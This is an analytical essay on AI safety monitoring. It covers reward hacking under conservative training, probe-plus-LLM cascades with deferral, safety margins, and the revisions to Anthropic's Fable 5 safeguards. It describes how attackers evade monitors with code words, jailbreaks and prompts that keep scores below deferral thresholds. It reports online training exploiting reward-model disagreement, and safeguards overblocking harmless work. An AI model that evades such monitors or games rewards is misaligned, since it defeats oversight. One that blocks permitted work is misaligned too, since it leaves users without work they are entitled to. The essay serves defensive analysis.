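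They trained Qwen3-14B offline at three levels of conservatism. They then trained each version online on maths problems, using the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. They measured true performance by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. To measure damage, they divided reward and accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over time.

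| Offline conservatism | Damage | Disagreement among reward models | Entropy before online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | about 0.81–0.82 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | about 0.81–0.82 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | about 0.81–0.82 |

The proposed explanation is that conservative training lowers the model's entropy (the randomness of its word choices), its answers become less varied and fall where the reward models disagree, and online training then exploits that disagreement.

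The experiments don't support such a strong conclusion. The paper reports three levels and no repeated runs. Three numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the claimed significance at the 5% level can't be right.

The damage measure is a bigger problem. It compares the growth of reward and accuracy relative to their starting values, and the difference was mostly negative, meaning that accuracy had grown more. In the least conservative run, the difference reached about −3 million, probably because accuracy started at zero. The formula would then divide by a constant of about 0.0000001, and an accuracy of 36% would give almost exactly this figure. If so, any correct answer would push the difference far below zero, where it doesn't count as damage, and the lowest damage score may be an artefact of the division.

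Runs with more offline conservatism also had a larger penalty for moving away from the offline model during the online stage, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The reward models were trained on general chat preferences, so rewards and maths accuracy could diverge simply because the reward models were inaccurate on maths.

The evidence for the mechanism is also weak. Entropy was nearly the same at all three levels of conservatism, and the most conservative model's entropy rose slightly during online training. That model's answers were closer to the reward models' training data than the other models' answers were, although the paper's conclusion describes them as pushed out of that data. One proposition states that entropy can't rise as conservatism increases, but its proof derives that entropy can't fall. Disagreement increased, but by only 3% between the two higher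 levels, while the damage more than tripled.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they need more levels, models and tasks. A conservative start could still make later exploitation worse. The theory of pessimism does not rule this out, because its guarantee concerns penalised rewards, not the model that training starts from. A fair test would use the same online penalty for every version, repeat each run with several random seeds, and report plain accuracy next to the reward.

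## Detecting failures and passing doubtful cases to a second judge

Many monitoring systems assume that a predictor errs where its score is uncertain, so a developer can find its errors by looking there. These systems pass the doubtful cases to a second judge, usually a large language model or a person, a practice researchers call deferral. Deferral works if most of the serious errors have uncertain scores, the measure of uncertainty still works on new kinds of requests, and the second judge does better than the predictor on the cases it receives.

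### Where the errors are

Some errors cluster near the threshold. Suppose a calibrated predictor flags requests that score above 0.5. If it passes a request that scores 0.45, that verdict has a 45% chance of being wrong, compared with 1% for a request that scores 0.01. These errors come from noise, because the text alone doesn't determine whether the request is harmful. For example, a programmer and a thief may paste in the same code.

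Even a calibrated predictor can have most of its misses far below a cautious threshold, because so much ordinary traffic scores very low. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, and of a million requests, 10,000 score 0.005 and 980,000 score 0.0001. The smaller group contains 50 harmful requests and the larger one 98, so two thirds of the misses are in the larger group. A reviewer would find one miss per 200 requests in the smaller group and one per 10,000 in the larger.

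Misspecification can be worse, because it can give harmful requests the lowest scores of all. Suppose 1% of ordinary requests to a chemistry service are harmful. Requests with cookery words are harmful only 0.1% of the time, and so are requests to tidy up an existing text. But when someone asks the service to tidy up a text full of cookery words, the words are usually code names for reagents, and 60% of such requests are harmful. If the training data don't include this combination, a logistic model fits everything else perfectly. Each feature divides the odds of harm by about 10, so the model's odds for both together are

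$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 0.099^2 \approx 0.0001 .$$

A reviewer who starts at the threshold and works downwards would reach these requests last.

Deferral can't resolve noise if the second judge reads the same text, even though the score shows where the noise is. A second judge might well correct errors caused by misspecification, such as those due to the cookery words, but the score doesn't flag these cases as doubtful, so they aren't passed on.

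Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make a similar distinction for classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. They compare these classifiers with an ideal one that abstains on its wrong verdicts first. If 90% of its verdicts are right, the ideal classifier could keep 90% of them without error. They attribute the shortfall of real classifiers to noise, models that are too simple, confidence that ranks verdicts in the wrong order, small samples, and practical problems such as distribution shift.

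Recalibration barely reduces the shortfall, because it rarely changes how verdicts rank by confidence. A developer who defers the least confident 10% of verdicts will defer the same cases before and after temperature scaling. To improve the ranking, the developer needs a confidence measure that uses more than the score.

The inequality for adding up these sources isn't safe to use as a numerical bound, though. Suppose every case has a 30% chance of being harmful and the classifier flags them all. If it keeps 30% of its verdicts, its accuracy on those is 70 points below the ideal, but the maximum gap under the inequality is 30. The term for an overly simple model is zero here, even though calling every case harmless would be right 70% of the time.

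### Signals that need no labels

Checking how close a score is to the threshold needs no extra computation, but it can't reveal confident errors. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) measured how common these errors are in a system that sorts videos into six kinds of harm and a safe category. A probe labels a video if its confidence is at least 0.9, and otherwise a language model that can process video reasons about the case. The probe reached this confidence on 67.4% of 644 validation videos, and 94.9% of those labels were correct. So about 22 videos got a confident wrong label, although some of these labels may only have confused one kind of harm with another. The researchers had also used these videos to select training examples, so the error rate on new videos is probably higher.

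Wording can also move a request's score out of the doubtful range. McKenzie and colleagues wrote prompts to mislead their probe for high-stakes requests, and it failed on those that advocated "responsible money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it came after a request for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona.

Disagreement between models is a different signal. If several predictors fit the training data equally well but give different verdicts on a new request, at least one of them is wrong. For a whole population, *ODD* (2025) builds on a quantity called the disagreement discrepancy,

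$$\Delta(h,h') = \epsilon_{\text{use}}(h,h') - \epsilon_{\text{test}}(h,h') ,$$

where $\epsilon(h,h')$ is the share of cases on which classifiers $h$ and $h'$ disagree. If $h'$ were the true labelling rule, $\Delta$ would be exactly the increase in $h$'s error rate between testing and use. Nobody has the true rule, so the method looks for a rival classifier that agrees with $h$ on the test data and disagrees with it as often as possible on the new data. It then assumes that the truth departs from $h$ no more than this rival does.

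How well this works depends on which rival models the search includes. In the earlier security example, no training request both asked about a flaw and named a live server. Retraining the logistic model on more data with the same gap gives 4% for the combination every time, so comparing the retrained copies gives no warning. A rival that flags only requests with both features gives the same answers as the model on all the training data but a different answer on every new request with both, so a search that includes this rival gives a warning.

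The search for a linear classifier that disagrees fails in the bookkeeping example if the training data contain no normal transfers, which consist of both steps. Every linear classifier that flags each step alone and passes an action with neither must also flag a normal transfer, so they all make the same mistake. Disagreement within ensembles of reward models likewise failed to reveal errors that the members shared.

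Agreement can still be informative when calibration fails. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested agreement as a predictor of image classifiers' accuracy on shifted data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, even though confidence no longer matched accuracy on either dataset. Rank correlation measures how well a method orders accuracies, but not how closely it estimates the actual error rate, which a developer would also need to know.

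A developer can also measure how far a request's activations are from those in the training data, which can reveal unfamiliar material even when the score is confident. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither distance in a model's features nor uncertainty is the same as being outside the training distribution. Distance may flag a harmless request in a new programming language and miss a harmful one made of familiar parts. Li, Lu and colleagues found that larger models, more data and better estimates of uncertainty don't remove the mismatch.

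When there are thousands of activations, distance from the average is especially poor at detecting combinations of them. If 4,000 activations are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance is about 4,000. If they are also normally distributed, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 89 across texts. A request with two activations three standard deviations from their averages has a squared distance only about 16 higher than usual, so the combination could go undetected even if it determines whether the request is harmful.

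### What unlabelled data can't settle

No label-free method can estimate a classifier's accuracy under every change in the data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer who knows everything about the labelled test population, and exactly how often each input occurs in use, still can't determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in use. The developer also needs assumptions that fix the true probability of each label for every new input. This makes estimating the accuracy as hard as finding the best possible predictor.

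A small example shows why. Suppose there are only two kinds of request, one that the predictor flags and one that it passes. Of 1,000 test requests, 100 are harmful, and the predictor flags 90 of these along with 90 of the 900 harmless ones. It therefore flags 18% of test requests. In use it flags 34%, and the developer has no labels. Two common assumptions lead to very different conclusions:

| What the developer assumes has stayed the same | Misses, share of traffic | False alarms, share of traffic | Total error |
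|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate within each kind of request (covariate shift) | 0.8% | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| Share of harmful and of harmless requests flagged (label shift) | 3.0% | 7.0% | 10.0% |

Both rows fit the flag rate of 34% exactly. Under covariate shift, people send more of the suspicious kind of request, and half of those are harmful, as before. Under label shift, the share of harmful requests itself has risen from 10% to 30%. If attackers have found a new wording that the predictor passes, neither assumption holds, and missed harmful requests could make up anything up to 66% of traffic.

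If either assumption is true, the developer can reuse the old labelled test cases by reweighting them. Under covariate shift, the developer weights each case by how much more common its kind has become. This works only if every kind of request in use appeared in the test data, so it can't handle new combinations. Under label shift, the developer can work out from the flag rate how common harm now is, as in the table, and reweight the harmful and harmless cases to match.

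Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of labelled test cases. The developer finds the confidence threshold that 2% of those cases fall below, say 0.7. If 6% of new cases fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate on the new cases is 6%. On standard image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

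Such an estimate helps little when harm is rare. If attackers find a code word that always makes harmful requests score 0.001, no additional cases fall below the confidence level, so the estimate doesn't change. The method also estimates overall accuracy, and if 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, missing every harmful request lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Checking with labels

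The most direct way to detect missed harmful requests is to label a random sample of the requests that the predictor passed. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the predictor misses a tenth of the harmful ones. About 1 passed request in 100,000 is then a miss, and a reviewer would have to label about 300,000 passed requests for a 95% chance of including at least one.

The reviewer's mistakes matter too. If they wrongly call 0.1% of harmless requests harmful, 300,000 labels will produce about 300 false findings and 3 real ones, so someone has to check each finding again.

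Sampling more heavily at higher scores lets the developer find some misses with fewer labels. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer counts each miss as $1/\pi$ misses, where $\pi$ was its chance of selection. Suppose 5 of the 10 misses are among the 10,000 passed requests with the highest scores. Labelling all of these finds the 5. A random sample of 10,000 from the other 990,000 has only about a 5% chance of including one of the remaining misses, which would then count as 99. Confident misses, which deferral can't reach, therefore also take the most labels to find by sampling.

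Starting with known harmful cases takes far fewer labels. If the predictor catches all of $n$ independent harmful cases, the calculation that gave 59 harmless cases also gives the largest miss rate $m$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If the predictor misses none of 30 harmful test cases, its miss rate is probably below 10%, and if it misses none of 300, the rate is probably below 1%. These bounds hold only if the cases resemble the harmful requests in real traffic. If the developer collects the cases from requests that the predictor flagged, the test can't reveal any misses. Cases from hired attackers avoid this problem, but real attackers may use different methods.

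An overall miss rate can also hide a group in which the predictor fails, so it helps to measure the rate separately for each language, format and type of attack. In data from Kramár and colleagues, two probes differed much more on jailbreaks than on plain attack prompts. The averaged linear probe missed 13.7% of short attack prompts, but 70.5% of the same prompts with known jailbreaks applied. The window-based attention probe missed 8.6% of the plain prompts and 2.4% of the jailbreaks.

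Each group's miss rate has to be measured on harmful cases from that group. If none of 300 such cases is missed, the group's miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. To make this claim for 20 groups at once, the developer has to divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 20. This raises the upper bound on each group's miss rate from $3/n$ to about $6/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases per group, or from 1% to about 2% with 300 cases.

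Checking one feature at a time can't detect a missing interaction, because fitting the probe already makes its average prediction match the actual rate of harm among cases with each feature. The developer has to compare predicted and actual harm among cases that have both features. In the security example, the model predicts a 4% chance of harm when both features are present. If 3 of 5 labelled requests with both features turn out to be harmful, that prediction is almost certainly wrong, since a true rate of 4% would produce at least 3 harmful requests out of 5 only about 0.06% of the time.

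Searching many combinations requires stronger evidence, but not dramatically more. 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so a developer who tests them all should accept a false-positive risk of only about one in ten million per pair. Finding 8 harmful requests among 13 would meet that standard. The developer can detect features without labels, and so can select requests with both features from the traffic and label only those. If the combination has never occurred, someone has to write examples.

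A developer who doesn't know which combinations to test can train a more flexible model to predict the probe's errors, much as MCGrad does to correct them. If the new model can predict the errors on held-out cases, the probe is failing to use information in its inputs. If it can't, the remaining errors could be noise, or the labelled data could lack the relevant cases.

### Deferring with two thresholds

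The basic deferral system of Kramár and colleagues is a cascade, a series of judges in which each settles the easy cases and passes the rest to the next. A probe computes a score $s$ for every request, and the developer sets two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If $s \le \tau_1$, the system allows the request. If $s \ge \tau_2$, the system blocks it. If $s$ falls between the two, a language model reads the request and decides whether to block it.

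The range of scores sent to a second judge should depend on the losses from errors and from asking the judge. Suppose the score is a calibrated probability of harm $p$, and the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 99 for a miss and 0.05 for asking the second judge. Passing the request then has an expected loss of $99p$, and blocking it has an expected loss of $1-p$. A perfect second judge is worth asking when both are above 0.05, which means for scores between about 0.0005 and 0.95. Almost all of this range is above 0.01, the threshold for blocking without a second judge.

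Second judges make mistakes too. If this one misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones, whatever the probe's score, asking has an expected cost of

$$0.05 + 0.1\times 99p + 0.05(1-p) .$$

Asking the second judge then has the lowest expected loss only for scores between about 0.0011 and 0.083. Above 0.083, the second judge's misses would do more harm than blocking the request immediately. The programmer's code review described earlier, with a score of 0.03, would go to the second judge.

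This calculation assumes that the second judge is equally reliable at every score. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule without that assumption. If all mistakes are equally costly, the system should defer a case $x$ when

$$P(\text{second judge right} \mid x) - P(\text{first judge right} \mid x) > c ,$$

where $c$ is the cost of asking. Suppose the first judge has a 60% chance of being right about one request and the second has 62%. For another request, the chances are 90% and 99%. A system that defers the least confident verdicts would start with the 60% case and gain 2 points, although deferring the other would gain 9.

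Using the first judge's confidence to decide which cases to defer works best when the second judge is about equally good on all cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which it can work badly: the second judge is a specialist that is excellent on some subjects and poor on others, the labels are so noisy that neither judge can do well on the doubtful cases, or distribution shift makes the first judge's confidence misleading. In these situations, they got better results by training a small extra model to predict from the input how much the second judge would help. That model needs labelled examples of both judges' mistakes, so it can't make this prediction for a kind of harm missing from those examples.

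### How cascades perform

Kramár and colleagues combined their window-based probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Alone, the probe had a weighted test error of 2.64% and Flash had 2.04%. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash brought the error below both figures. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash also did better than Flash alone. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers found the best operating point using the test results, which makes its error look slightly too low.

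Sending more than the optimal share of cases to Flash increased the error. This is plausible because the two judges have different strengths. The probe missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks and Flash missed 8.7%, but Flash was much better at recognising attacks disguised as stories. When the probe is confident about a jailbreak, passing the case to Flash can make the decision worse.

McKenzie and colleagues used a different band when detecting high-stakes requests. They sent the language model a fixed share of cases, those with probe scores closest to the median, and averaged the two judges' scores. With most language models, the combination ranked requests better than either judge alone, even when the language model was worse than the probe. With the strongest one, Llama 3.3 70B, the combination came close to the language model alone but didn't beat it, and used a fraction of the compute.

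The median rule suits the test data because half of the requests were high-stakes, which put the median score roughly where the two classes met. In traffic with 1 high-stakes request in 100, the median score belongs to an ordinary request, so the rule would mostly send the second judge cases that were never in doubt.

Anthropic's production system has only one threshold for deferral. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a linear probe monitors every exchange, and if its score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange as well. The final score is a weighted sum of the two judges' raw scores:

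$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

The probe therefore can't block anything without the classifier, but its score still counts after the classifier has scored the case. In the December 2025 trial that produced the 0.05% flag rate, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. Fewer than 1 in 100 of those cases were ultimately flagged, so the probe can use a low threshold without annoying many users.

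An earlier cascade screened all traffic with a small language model that used a third as much compute as the second judge, and sent about 10% on to that judge. If the second judge uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the earlier cascade used an average of $\tfrac13 + 0.10 \approx 0.43$ units. The probe uses almost no compute, so the new cascade uses about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much, which matches the reported reduction.

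The evidence on robustness is less clear. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems tested. But they found five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier cascade, and at that same rate there would be a 48% chance of finding one or none in the new system. Better evidence for combining the judges comes from about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. On these, the Haiku-based classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with another language-model classifier's, and adding the probe improved robustness more than adding that other classifier.

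The second judge can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. On a test set of AI-generated videos, deferral in Nahin and colleagues' system raised accuracy, averaged over seven categories, from 73.1% to 76.7%. This matched the accuracy of running the slow judge on every video and took about a third of the time. But the false positive rate, the share of harmless videos not labeled "safe", rose from 12.4% to 20.5%.

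All these systems use bands that a developer chose on earlier data, and the share of cases inside the band can change. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small safety classifier. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, answers, conversations and records of AI agents' actions. Training penalised the classifier if its confidence in one version of a case differed too much from the average probability it gave the right label in the other versions. Overconfidence was penalised twice as heavily as underconfidence.

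They then set a confidence threshold so that the classifier would decide at least 80% of cases in familiar formats and defer the rest. The table shows the results on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules, with and without the penalty.

| Benchmark | Decided without deferral, no penalty | F1 on those cases | Decided without deferral, with penalty | F1 on those cases | F1 on all cases, with penalty |
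|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agents' actions) | 34% | 87.5 | 73% | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench (given rules) | 42% | 79.9 | 78% | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| DynaBench (given rules) | 41% | 85.4 | 76% | 82.3 | 74.9 |

Pham and colleagues prefer the version with the penalty because it sends the second judge about as many cases as planned. Without the penalty, the second judge would receive about 60% of cases instead of 20%. But deferring more often on unfamiliar material may be reasonable, and the version without the penalty gave better verdicts on the cases it kept. The two versions decided different shares of the cases, so these figures don't show which one has the more useful confidence scores. On PolicyGuardBench, deferring the least confident 22% of cases improved F1 by only 2.4 points, so most of the classifier's errors there were confident ones.

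### Misses that deferral can't reach

A cascade misses a harmful request if the first judge's score is too low for deferral, or if the second judge passes it:

$$P(\text{miss}) = P(s \le \tau_1) + P(\tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \text{ and the second judge passes it}) ,$$

where all probabilities are for harmful requests. Suppose 4 of 100 harmful requests score below $\tau_1$ and 16 are in the band. If the second judge misses a tenth of those in the band, the cascade misses 5.6% of harmful requests. A perfect second judge would reduce this only to 4%. Lowering $\tau_1$ helps, but most harmless traffic has low scores too, so the second judge's workload can grow very quickly.

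In Anthropic's design, an attacker doesn't need to fool the stronger, Haiku-based classifier, because an attack that keeps the probe's score below the deferral threshold never reaches it. Sending a random sample of low-scoring traffic to the second judge would catch some of these attacks. If a provider handled 100 million requests a day and the probe missed one harmful request per 100,000 it passed, a 1% sample would include about 10 misses a day. If the second judge flagged 0.05% of harmless requests, the sample would also produce about 500 false alarms a day.

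The other limit is that two judges can make the same mistake. On attacks disguised as stories, Kramár and colleagues' probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. If Flash checked every attack that the probe missed, the share still undetected would be 8.8% with independent errors, but 20.7% if every attack that fooled Flash also fooled the probe. A developer can't work out how often the errors overlap from the separate error rates, and has to count the cases that both judges miss.

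Two judges trained on the same data are more likely to make the same mistakes. For the tests on recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the same exchanges as the separate classifiers, with labels from another classifier of the same family. Written rules define what counts as harmful in this training data. If the rules leave out a kind of harm, both judges will probably pass requests involving it with confidence, and their agreement will look like evidence that those requests are safe.

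## What a safety margin buys

Deferral can't catch harmful requests that score too low to reach the second judge. A developer who worries about such misses can lower the blocking threshold from $\tau$ to $\tau-\delta$. The band of width $\delta$ between them is the safety margin. Most requests in this band are harmless, but the system blocks them all so that fewer harmful ones pass.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the purpose of a safety margin is to give more confidence "that all harmful requests will be blocked". Its diagrams place requests along a line from benign to harmful, with the classifier's boundary as a point on the line. In this picture, each move of the boundary towards the benign end adds protection. The picture is right only if the classifier's scores rank requests roughly by how harmful they are.

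### The premise behind the margin

Let $s^*(x)$ be the score that an ideal predictor would give request $x$, so that the harmful requests are exactly those with $s^*(x) > \tau$. Let $s(x)$ be the score that the actual predictor gives. Suppose that no harmful request's score is too low by more than $\delta$. Then for every harmful request

$$s(x) \;\ge\; s^*(x) - \delta \;>\; \tau - \delta ,$$

and the system blocks them all. The reasoning is valid, and it resembles the guarantee for pessimistic rewards, which also depended on an honest bound on the error. With such a bound, the predictor can be uncalibrated or misspecified and the margin still works. Without it, the conclusion doesn't follow.

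Tests don't establish the bound, because it has to hold for every harmful request. A threshold certified by counting test results covers only requests like those in the test, so it may fail on kinds of harm the test left out.

The error can be very large. The chemistry service's model estimated a probability of harm of about 0.0001 for requests to tidy up texts full of cookery words, although 60% of those requests were harmful. In log-odds, their score was −9.2 when it should have been 0.4. All other requests scored −6.9 or more, so a margin wide enough to catch these requests would block all of the service's traffic.

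A margin helps against attackers who can lower a score only a little. If a harmful request scores 2, an attacker has to lower the score by 2 points to pass a threshold of 0, and by 3 points to pass a threshold of −1. How much harder the extra point makes the attack depends on the predictor. If a single code word lowers the score by 10 points, the extra point makes no difference.

### Where the bound can be proved

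Control engineers can sometimes prove such a bound. A control barrier function $h$ assigns a number to every state of a machine, such as a robot's position and speed, and is zero or positive only in safe states. In each of these states, the controller needs an action $u$ that satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) + k\,h(x) \ge 0 ,$$

where $\dot h(x,u)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $k$ is a positive constant. If the controller always chooses such an action, $h$ can shrink towards zero but never falls below it, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one.

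Developers who learn $h$ from recordings can check this condition only in the recorded states. Let $q(x)$ be the highest value of the left-hand side that any action achieves in state $x$. Suppose that $q$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that every state in the region is within $\varepsilon$ of a recorded one. If $q$ is at least $L\varepsilon$ in every recorded state, then for any state $x$ and the recorded state $x_i$ nearest to it,

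$$q(x) \;\ge\; q(x_i) - L\,\|x - x_i\| \;\ge\; L\varepsilon - L\varepsilon \;=\; 0 .$$

A margin equal to the smoothness constant $L$ times the spacing of the data is therefore enough. If $q$ changes by at most 2 per metre and no state is more than 5 centimetres from a recorded one, a margin of 0.1 is enough. The engineer gets $L$ from the known physics of the machine and from limits on how steep the learned function can be. Halving the spacing halves the required margin, but takes about 4 times as many recordings if a state has two coordinates and 64 times as many if it has six.

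### Why language has no such constant

Half of this proof carries over to a linear probe. The probe's score changes by at most $\|w\|$, the length of its weight vector, per unit of distance between averaged activations, so the developer knows $L$ exactly. But the developer doesn't know $\varepsilon$, the largest distance from any harmful request to the nearest harmful example whose score is known to be high enough.

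A rough calculation suggests that $\varepsilon$ is far too large for the margin to be practical. If each text has 4,000 independent activations with a standard deviation of 1, two random texts are about 89 units apart, and the nearest of 70,000 training examples is about 86 units from a new text. If $\|w\| = 1$, scores also have a standard deviation of 1, so the proof would require a margin of 86 standard deviations. Every request anyone is likely to send would fall within that margin. Real activations are correlated, so the distances are shorter, but nobody can say how far a new kind of harmful request might be from the known ones.

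Measuring distance by the number of words changed doesn't help either. In the programmer's code review, replacing "fix" with "use" makes a harmless request harmful. If one word can move a request from one end of the scale to the other, the smoothness constant per word is as large as the whole scale. Two different requests differ by at least one word, so the margin would also have to be as large as the whole scale.

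### Three groups of requests

Without a proof, how much a margin helps depends on how the harmful requests are scored. Suppose harmless requests have normally distributed scores with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. 95% of harmful requests are direct, and their scores have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The other 5% are compositional. The predictor can't represent the combination that makes them harmful, so their scores have the same distribution as those of harmless requests.

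| Threshold | Direct harms missed | Compositional harms missed | All harms missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 98% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| −1 | 0.1% | 84% | 4.3% | 16% |
| −2 | 0.003% | 50% | 2.5% | 50% |
| −3 | under 0.001% | 16% | 0.8% | 84% |

Lowering the threshold from 0 to −1 cuts missed direct harms by a factor of 17, but when compositional harms are included, total misses fall only from 7.0% to 4.3%. Compositional harms make up 97% of the remaining misses, so a developer who tests only on direct harms would overestimate how much the margin helps.

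In every row, the share of compositional harms caught equals the share of harmless requests flagged. The margin catches these harms only by blocking more requests of every kind, so blocking a random 16% of requests would catch as many compositional harms as the threshold of −1 does.

A predictor that could represent the combination would do far better. If the compositional harms scored like the direct ones, a threshold of 0 would miss 2.3% of all harms and flag 2.3% of harmless requests. The original predictor with a threshold of −2 misses slightly more harms and flags half of all harmless requests.

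### When the stakes justify a wide margin

A margin can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every harmful request. By the cost rule, the system should block a request if the odds that it is harmful exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. With the three groups above, the odds at score $s$ are

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\,\big(0.95\,e^{4s} + 0.05\big) .$$

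The exponential term is the evidence about direct harms, and it shrinks quickly as the score falls. The constant 0.05 comes from the compositional harms and keeps the odds from falling below about 1 in 200,000, however low the score is.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 |
| 150,000 | −1.0 |
| 199,000 | −2.1 |
| more than 200,000 | block everything |

If a miss is more than 200,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to block everything, whatever the score. This is because 5% of harms are hidden. If all harms were direct, the best threshold at a ratio of 200,000 would be about −0.75, and the system would flag only about 11% of harmless requests.

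The right safety margin depends as much on how bad a false alarm is as on how bad a miss is. If blocked users get an answer from a weaker model, and they find this a tenth as annoying as a refusal, preventing one miss justifies ten times as many false alarms as it would with refusals. A less annoying fallback therefore supports a wider margin.

### The margin around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a large practical example of a safety margin. The company made the margin for cybersecurity much wider than in any earlier launch. It went further for biology, sending most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and admitted that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

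Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It was no longer certain this was enough, because it had become concerned about well-resourced attackers and the new models could do more real scientific work. For example, they could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

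Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the broad block as a way to release the model sooner. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months, and misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This argument rests on the consequences of delay and misuse, and it doesn't assume that every harmful request scores nearly as high as it should. A classifier that blocks almost all biology can catch a disguised request just by recognising that it is about biology.

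The safety margin also caused many false alarms. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reports that the blocking became a running joke and that harmless requests triggered the safeguards, sometimes stopping a session mid-task.

Anthropic has revised the safeguards several times since the launch:

| 2026 | Change | Effect on blocking |
|---|---|---|
| June | New cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging |
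| August | New rules and a retrained classifier for biology | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
| September (Fable 5.1) | More precise cybersecurity safeguards; finding software flaws now allowed | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |

The June change followed a report of a bypass. According to Anthropic, the bypass reached only routine defensive work inside the margin. In August, Anthropic rewrote its rules on which biology is permitted, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now get through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

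Pogorelec reported that cybersecurity blocks fell by about a further 60% with Fable 5.2, released in November. Anthropic still describes its cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong.

Benchmark scores also indicate how much the blocking lowers performance, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a scientific computing benchmark. The two benchmarks are different, so the smaller gap doesn't show that version 5.2 blocks less.

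Some of the margin is needed because users are told when a request is blocked. An attacker who sees each block can keep rewording a request until it passes, and a wider margin makes that search longer. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic on a separate set of safeguards, which limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. At first, Anthropic didn't tell users when these safeguards took effect. It explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. After an outcry, it apologised and made the safeguards visible.

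### Whether more harm got through

Anthropic's posts about the August and September revisions don't give a rate of missed harm before or after the changes. On biology, Anthropic writes only that it checked the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. On cybersecurity, it reports that its own staff and outside organisations tested Fable 5.1 extensively and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That is reassuring about the worst attacks but doesn't show how many ordinary harmful requests get through.

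The closest thing to a miss rate comes from the June launch. In an outside partner's test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of requests, so the result doesn't show how low the miss rate is. The test also used only single messages, so it can't show how the classifiers handle harm spread over a conversation.

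The 85% fall in biology blocks can't fill this gap, because it could have happened whether or not the new classifier misses more harm.

### Moving the threshold or retraining the predictor

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, retraining the predictor or narrowing the definition of harm. These methods have very different effects on missed harm. Suppose the threshold in the three-group example is −1 and the developer wants fewer false alarms.

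| | Harmless requests flagged | Direct harms missed | Compositional harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.9% | 0.1% | 84% |
| Threshold raised to 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 98% |
| Retrained so that harmless requests average −3 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 98% |

Raising the threshold and retraining each cut false alarms by 86%, almost exactly the reduction that Anthropic reported for biology. Raising the threshold gives up the margin's protection against direct harms, but retraining keeps it because it moves the harmless requests without moving the direct harms.

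The last column assumes that the retrained predictor still can't tell compositional harms from harmless requests. Retraining then lowers the scores of both, and the system misses 98% of compositional harms instead of 84%. The old predictor caught some of them by accident, as part of its false alarms. Improving the predictor can therefore let more harm through, and a test on direct harms wouldn't reveal it.

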